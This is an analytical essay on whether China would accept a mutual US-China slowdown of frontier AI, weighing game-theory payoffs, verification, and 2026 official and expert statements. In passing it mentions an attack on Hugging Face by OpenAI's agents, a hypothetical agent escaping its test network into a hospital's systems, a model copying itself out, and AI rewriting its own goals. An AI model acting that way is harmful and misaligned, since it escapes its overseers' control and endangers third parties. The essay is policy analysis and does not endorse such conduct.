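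The hardest objection to answer is that the other side will race anyway. One advocate of racing, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, says there is "no pause button" and thinks compliance with any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. In the worked game, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that starting a race makes the rival more likely to join.

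Their conclusion depends on payoffs they chose. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4. They later raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 and lower the value of racing alone to 3, which turns the game into a stag hunt. They give reasons for each change, but someone who thinks the dangers are small could reasonably change the numbers back.

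China could also rely on threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project to build superintelligence. That might protect a country that is behind, but if cyberattacks stopped working, the country would have to threaten missile strikes on data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military power instead of racing or slowing AI down. If China did the same, being left behind would harm it less and it could accept more doubt about American compliance.

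### Where the two-country game breaks down

The game treats each country as a single player, but a pause can fail if any one company thinks its next model is safe. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would do so. Governments would have to control their own companies before they could credibly promise each other to pause.

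Governments are also divided and change over time. An American president could sign an agreement that Congress refused to fund or the next president abandoned. If Beijing saw a 10% chance each year that Washington would break the agreement, the chance of a break within four years would be 34%, just above the one-third limit in the worked game.

The two countries may also disagree about q. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and benefits, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington put q at 12% and Beijing at 5%, China would be tempted to break a freeze that the United States wanted to keep. Such a gap is plausible. In 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, rated loss of control as unlikely. Joint safety tests could narrow the gap by giving both governments the same evidence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*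 (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Compliance in China would depend on regulators who can't refuse the Party. In 2020, financial regulators blocked Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after founder Jack Ma's criticism of regulation alarmed central leaders. The episode shows how quickly Beijing can stop a powerful company. It also shows why Americans might not trust a Chinese regulator's certificate of compliance, since the regulator would probably help if the leadership decided to cheat.

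Local officials could cheat on a pause even if the leadership didn't want to. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials in a city that depended on a successful AI company would have a similar reason to hide a training run.

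Beijing could use central inspectors for AI too, along with the Party committees inside companies. Foreign governments would still want their own access. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civil nuclear sites in China are a limited precedent, and there the agency works with Chinese regulators who are not independent of the Party. But inspecting AI would be harder than measuring uranium, because the owners can copy or delete software in minutes.

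## How China has answered proposals to slow down

China's two highest-ranking leaders spoke in mid-2026 about the need to keep AI under control. In September, the Foreign Ministry dismissed an American call to slow down as "fearmongering". In the official statements described here, China neither offers to slow general AI development nor rules out a slowdown on equal terms with the United States. These statements are hard to interpret because the most prominent proposal came from an American executive who also wanted to keep China behind.

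### Before 2026

It isn't clear whether any Chinese official replied to the pause letter of March 2023. The Politburo's statement a month later set domestic policy rather than answering the letter, and its line on general AI did not mention a halt.

Chinese officials were also reluctant at first to discuss AI safety with Washington. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials disliked holding such talks while competition was intensifying, and they resented American export controls. He says they became willing to talk after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead on the issue, and that they had little to lose by talking.

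The US and Chinese governments held one round of formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, and Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons that November. The talks did not resume before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The US was partly responsible for the gap. According to Gewirtz, senior officials in Trump's second administration, including Vice President JD Vance, mocked AI safety and didn't want a dialogue about it.

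### Li Qiang in Dalian and Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, said at the World Economic Forum's "Summer Davos" conference in Dalian in June 2026 that AI had boosted innovation, but that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". He added that "there could be serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

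In the reported remarks, Li mentioned rules but not slowing the technology down so that rules could catch up. He also spoke of losing control of "technology", which could mean people misusing AI as well as AI not following its operators' instructions. He was speaking to foreign executives and also told them that China was a "safe haven" for the world economy, so he had a reason to make Beijing sound responsible.

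Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first of his four points was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he said. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026) interprets as criticism of American limits on chip sales.

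Taken literally, Xi's first sentence would require developers to stop building any system that people couldn't control, whichever country was ahead. The accounts of the speech don't mention a threshold, test or authority for deciding when control was in doubt.

A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), an article by Zhong Yan about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely, but also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

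Zhong writes that the right response is "by no means" (决不是) to refuse to develop or use AI, but to speed up governance while developing it. He thinks strict European regulation holds back innovation, and blames the incident on America's market-led approach. He also asks the world's leading AI companies to conduct their research "prudently". Zhong rejects giving up AI altogether, but hardly any supporters of a pause propose that, so the article is only weak evidence that China would reject a limited halt to the largest training runs.

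### The replies of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. He wanted Washington to keep its chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models.

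The next day, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in state media calling AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution". Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen was most concerned about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could damage social stability, followed by cyber threats to personal data. Chen did not mention human extinction.

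Chen mostly feared that people, especially foreign adversaries, would use AI against the Party. A pause in training would do little about this, because existing models can produce deepfakes. Such fears could even be a reason to want stronger Chinese models for defence. Chen's essay appeared only a day after Amodei's, so he probably didn't write it as a reply, which makes it better evidence of his ministry's own priorities.

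Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, gave the official reply on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and would serve nobody's interest. He wanted countries to develop AI openly and inclusively, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In the remarks quoted there, Guo did not discuss Amodei's case for independent evaluators or say what China would do if the United States slowed down too.

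News reports disagree about whether ministry spokesman Guo called the proposal part of a Cold War playbook. Mint attributes the phrase to him, but NDTV Profit attributes it to Global Times, a state-backed newspaper. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, citing Bloomberg, also reports that the newspaper went further than the ministry. The phrase is probably the newspaper's, so it is weaker evidence of government policy than Guo's own words.

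On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement. One part of the party-state was therefore warning of a danger that another part accused Americans of exaggerating. The two positions are compatible if Beijing accepts that the risk exists but distrusts the people proposing a slowdown.

China's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model earlier that year may be more revealing than these statements. According to Mint, the model's ability to find security flaws alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it.

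Some Chinese engineers told the newspaper that an existential threat still seemed distant because their models were months or more behind. Qian, whose work on Chinese AGI efforts is discussed earlier, suggests that Americans may be seeing more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers could become more worried as they catch up. But Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, plans to address the danger without stopping work. He told staff in July that the company would work for two years on AI that improves itself and spend billions of dollars on what he called "extreme safety governance".

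### The dialogue agreed in May

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry said the presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI but gave no agenda for the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

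Bessent's aim could hurt China more than the United States, because serious limits on proliferation would restrict the open-weight releases that most leading Chinese developers rely on.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader agenda before the summit. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". The second remark is an argument for testing AI systems early, and doesn't commit either side to slowing development.

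Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the Americans were pushing the subject more than the Chinese were. He told ChinaTalk he had very low expectations of a grand bargain in which each side held back because the other did. He preferred technical talks about testing, because Chinese companies' voluntary tests for severe risks were far behind those of American companies. Such talks carry a risk, since learning how to test for a dangerous capability can help a developer build it.

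Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) dates the agreement on the dialogue to 26 September and says the next session was due in November.

An incident channel would help if, for example, an agent that an American company was testing broke out of its test network and got into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and suspect the US government. If American officials could quickly tell them what had happened and how to block the agent, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. But officials would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and neither government would have to slow development to take part.

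In September, China's Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", CNA (2026) reported. Three days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The ministry was therefore responding to an American name for AI in general, so its statement is not evidence that China wants to negotiate about superintelligence in the strict sense.

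The two presidents met for a third time on 19 November, at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't define the guardrails, which could be anything from human control of weapons to limits on training. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

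By early December, six months after the two governments first agreed to talk, it wasn't clear whether the new dialogue had ever met. Bessent had predicted in May that talks would begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July, but Beijing had not confirmed that timetable at the time. The Free Press Journal, citing a South China Morning Post report, says the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism is unclear. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, though the two sides may have had some contact in private.

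### Liu Chong's proposal and other ideas for the talks

The proposal closest to a mutual pause came from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security. He proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms, including when developers should slow or halt training.

Any mutual halt would require shared definitions. If the two countries agreed to stop training when a model showed signs of "loss of control", Americans might apply this to a model that copied itself out of a test network. Chinese officials might also apply it to a model that explained how to make a chemical weapon, because TC260 has used the phrase that way. Each side could then accuse the other of ignoring an obvious trigger. A working definition would have to name the behaviour, the test that detects it and who runs the test.

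Liu's proposal is more significant than an ordinary academic's because his employer, CICIR, is directly connected to the security services. That connection doesn't make the proposal official, since governments can use think tanks to try out ideas that they may later disown. The September essay by Liu's minister did not mention extinction, so the ministry may not share Liu's interest in stopping rules.

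Other Chinese experts wanted narrower cooperation. Around the time of the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and communication about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the consensus on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for carrying it out.

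Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but only on reciprocal terms. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone, and warned against using AI security to justify controls on open-source models and cloud services. AI Safety in China, which summarises these articles, notes that they help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy. Cai's conditions would probably also rule out a pause in which Washington set the threshold and kept its chip controls.

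In an essay published on 13 May, CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause crises, including nuclear, biological, financial and social ones, and argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead an international response. That argument gives China a reason to negotiate directly with the United States, though Chinese diplomats prefer to stress in public that every country should have a say. In June, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not the preserve of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

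### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

The *Qiushi* article that warned of a threat to human survival appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It called the danger *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), usually translated as "intelligence explosion".

In English, "intelligence explosion" means recursive self-improvement that keeps getting faster. The Chinese press covered the idea in October, after Hinton and 21 other scholars warned that a year of progress could take five weeks, about ten times the normal pace. DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) uses a slightly different term, *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸). *Baozha* means an explosion, such as a bomb's, while *baofa* can also describe a sudden burst or outbreak.

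According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers therefore understand the *Qiushi* phrase loosely, as a burst of progress in AI. The choice of word gives this reading some support, but the strict reading fits the rest of the warning better, because a burst of progress alone would not explain how AI could acquire goals of its own and threaten human survival.

The article's authority is harder to judge. *Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee, and its editors would not casually print a warning about human survival. But it publishes everything from Xi's speeches to scholars' essays, which carry different weight, so Sheehan could be right that the wording is exceptional even if it is only the journal's own view.

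Party journals had also published very different views that year. In June, *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays by three scholars. In one, Yang Jianlei dismissed panic about machines replacing humans as a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He wrote that AI was a tool without consciousness or values of its own, not "digital life". In July, *Qiushi*'s website described loss of control over AI as a risk that more and more people took seriously, and in November *Qiushi* itself warned about human survival.

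This could be a real change of mind, since incidents such as the Hugging Face attack happened in between. But three articles by different writers don't establish a trend, and editors may just be allowing debate. The timing of the November article isn't strong evidence that it was meant as a signal to Washington, because *Qiushi* normally comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month. If the leadership meant to change policy, other party media would probably explain the new line, and ministries would start using the same language in their documents.

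### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new essays about the dangers of rapid AI progress. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Amodei also listed principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Two days later, several senior Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the forum with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the forum that development was "paramount" and argued that regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry.

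Gao did accept some limits, saying restrictions should target AI that could exceed its original design limits or independently rewrite its own goals (The Free Press Journal). Such restrictions might cover many systems, including Zhipu's planned "fully self-training system" if it chose what its successor should learn, which is close to setting its own goals. Gao and Amodei may therefore disagree less about recursive self-improvement than about whether to slow other AI development.

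Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross limits of this kind. If they can't predict this, a rule against systems that rewrite their goals might take effect only once such a system exists. Regulators could require a halt at an earlier warning sign, but that would be closer to the general slowdown that Gao opposes. Xue said recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he favoured continuous checks on models' behaviour over slower development.

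Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He wanted AI to follow the example of civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also urged Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

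The aviation comparison supports more restraint than Gong may have intended. Regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. In 2019, China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. AI regulation modelled on aviation would need an authority that could keep a model out of use until its developer showed that it was safe, and China has such an authority only for some public services.

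These three speakers were not announcing government policy, but they are better informed than most outsiders about what Beijing would tolerate. None of them supported the American executives' call, though all three agreed that the two countries could cooperate on safety.

### Washington's refusals

American officials rejected Amodei's September proposal even more openly than China did. On 13 September, a day before Guo spoke in Beijing, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were behind the warnings. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that he was not at all worried about a threat from AI, and that he put the American lead at about a year.

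Vance compared AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow (24 Chasa's *Тръмп се обяви за човек с високо IQ*). Like Gong, Sacks suspects that the companies calling for restraint would profit from it.

Each government also thinks a slowdown would help the other. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Global Times argued that Amodei's proposal could limit China's technological progress. These claims can both be partly true, because the proposal's slowdown of American companies would give China time to catch up, while its tighter chip controls would make catching up harder.

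In September, Guo was responding for China to the head of a private company, whom Trump opposed, so Guo could dismiss the idea of a mutual halt without turning down an actual deal. Trump's position had softened by November, when he spoke of joint guardrails, but the US government had still not offered China a mutual halt.

### Any slowdown, or an American lead?

The two main readings of China's replies are that Beijing rejects any slowdown of general AI, or that it rejects only one that would preserve the American lead. Under the second reading, Beijing might accept a pause on different terms, as a country that is behind may do in the previous section's worked game.

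| Statement | Which reading it favours | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi on human control, July | Neither | He set a requirement but did not discuss pace |
| *Qiushi*'s website, July | Rejects any slowdown, slightly | It ruled out giving up AI without mentioning an American lead |
| Guo on "fearmongering", September | Neither | Amodei had combined a slowdown with chip controls |
| Cai on frameworks that Washington defines | Rejects a US lead | She objected to unequal terms and supported reciprocal ones |
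| Liu on when to halt training | Rejects a US lead | Shared terms for a halt are pointless if China would never agree to one |
| Gao on development | Rejects any general slowdown | He opposed curbs on progress as a whole but accepted some on particular systems |
| Gong on pace | Rejects a US lead, slightly | He objected to who was setting the pace and accepted evidence as a reason |

The statements that best distinguish between the two readings come from scholars and advisers, who can't commit the government. Officials' statements fit both almost equally well. This vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets Beijing criticise Washington without ruling out a deal.

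Beijing did not propose a mutual halt, which is some evidence for the first reading. If it wanted one on equal terms, it could have said so in September at little risk, because Trump would almost certainly have refused and China would have looked like the more responsible power. However, Chinese leaders may have worried that such an offer would confuse officials at home, whom they had just told to spread AI as fast as possible. A country that is behind also has reason to delay negotiations until its position improves.

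It is also possible that the leadership hasn't decided. Sheehan asked people involved in China's 2025 safety framework what its new passages on loss of control meant for policy. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Chinese policy may have become firmer since then, but the mixed messages of 2026 are what one would expect from a government that is still deciding.

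I think the evidence slightly favours the second reading, mainly because Chinese experts close to the government keep discussing limits on equal terms. The evidence is weaker for a general pause than for limits on particular dangerous systems, which even Gao supports. An American offer to cap both countries' training runs and relax chip controls would test this properly. If China refused, that would be much stronger evidence that it would not pause than anything Guo said in September.
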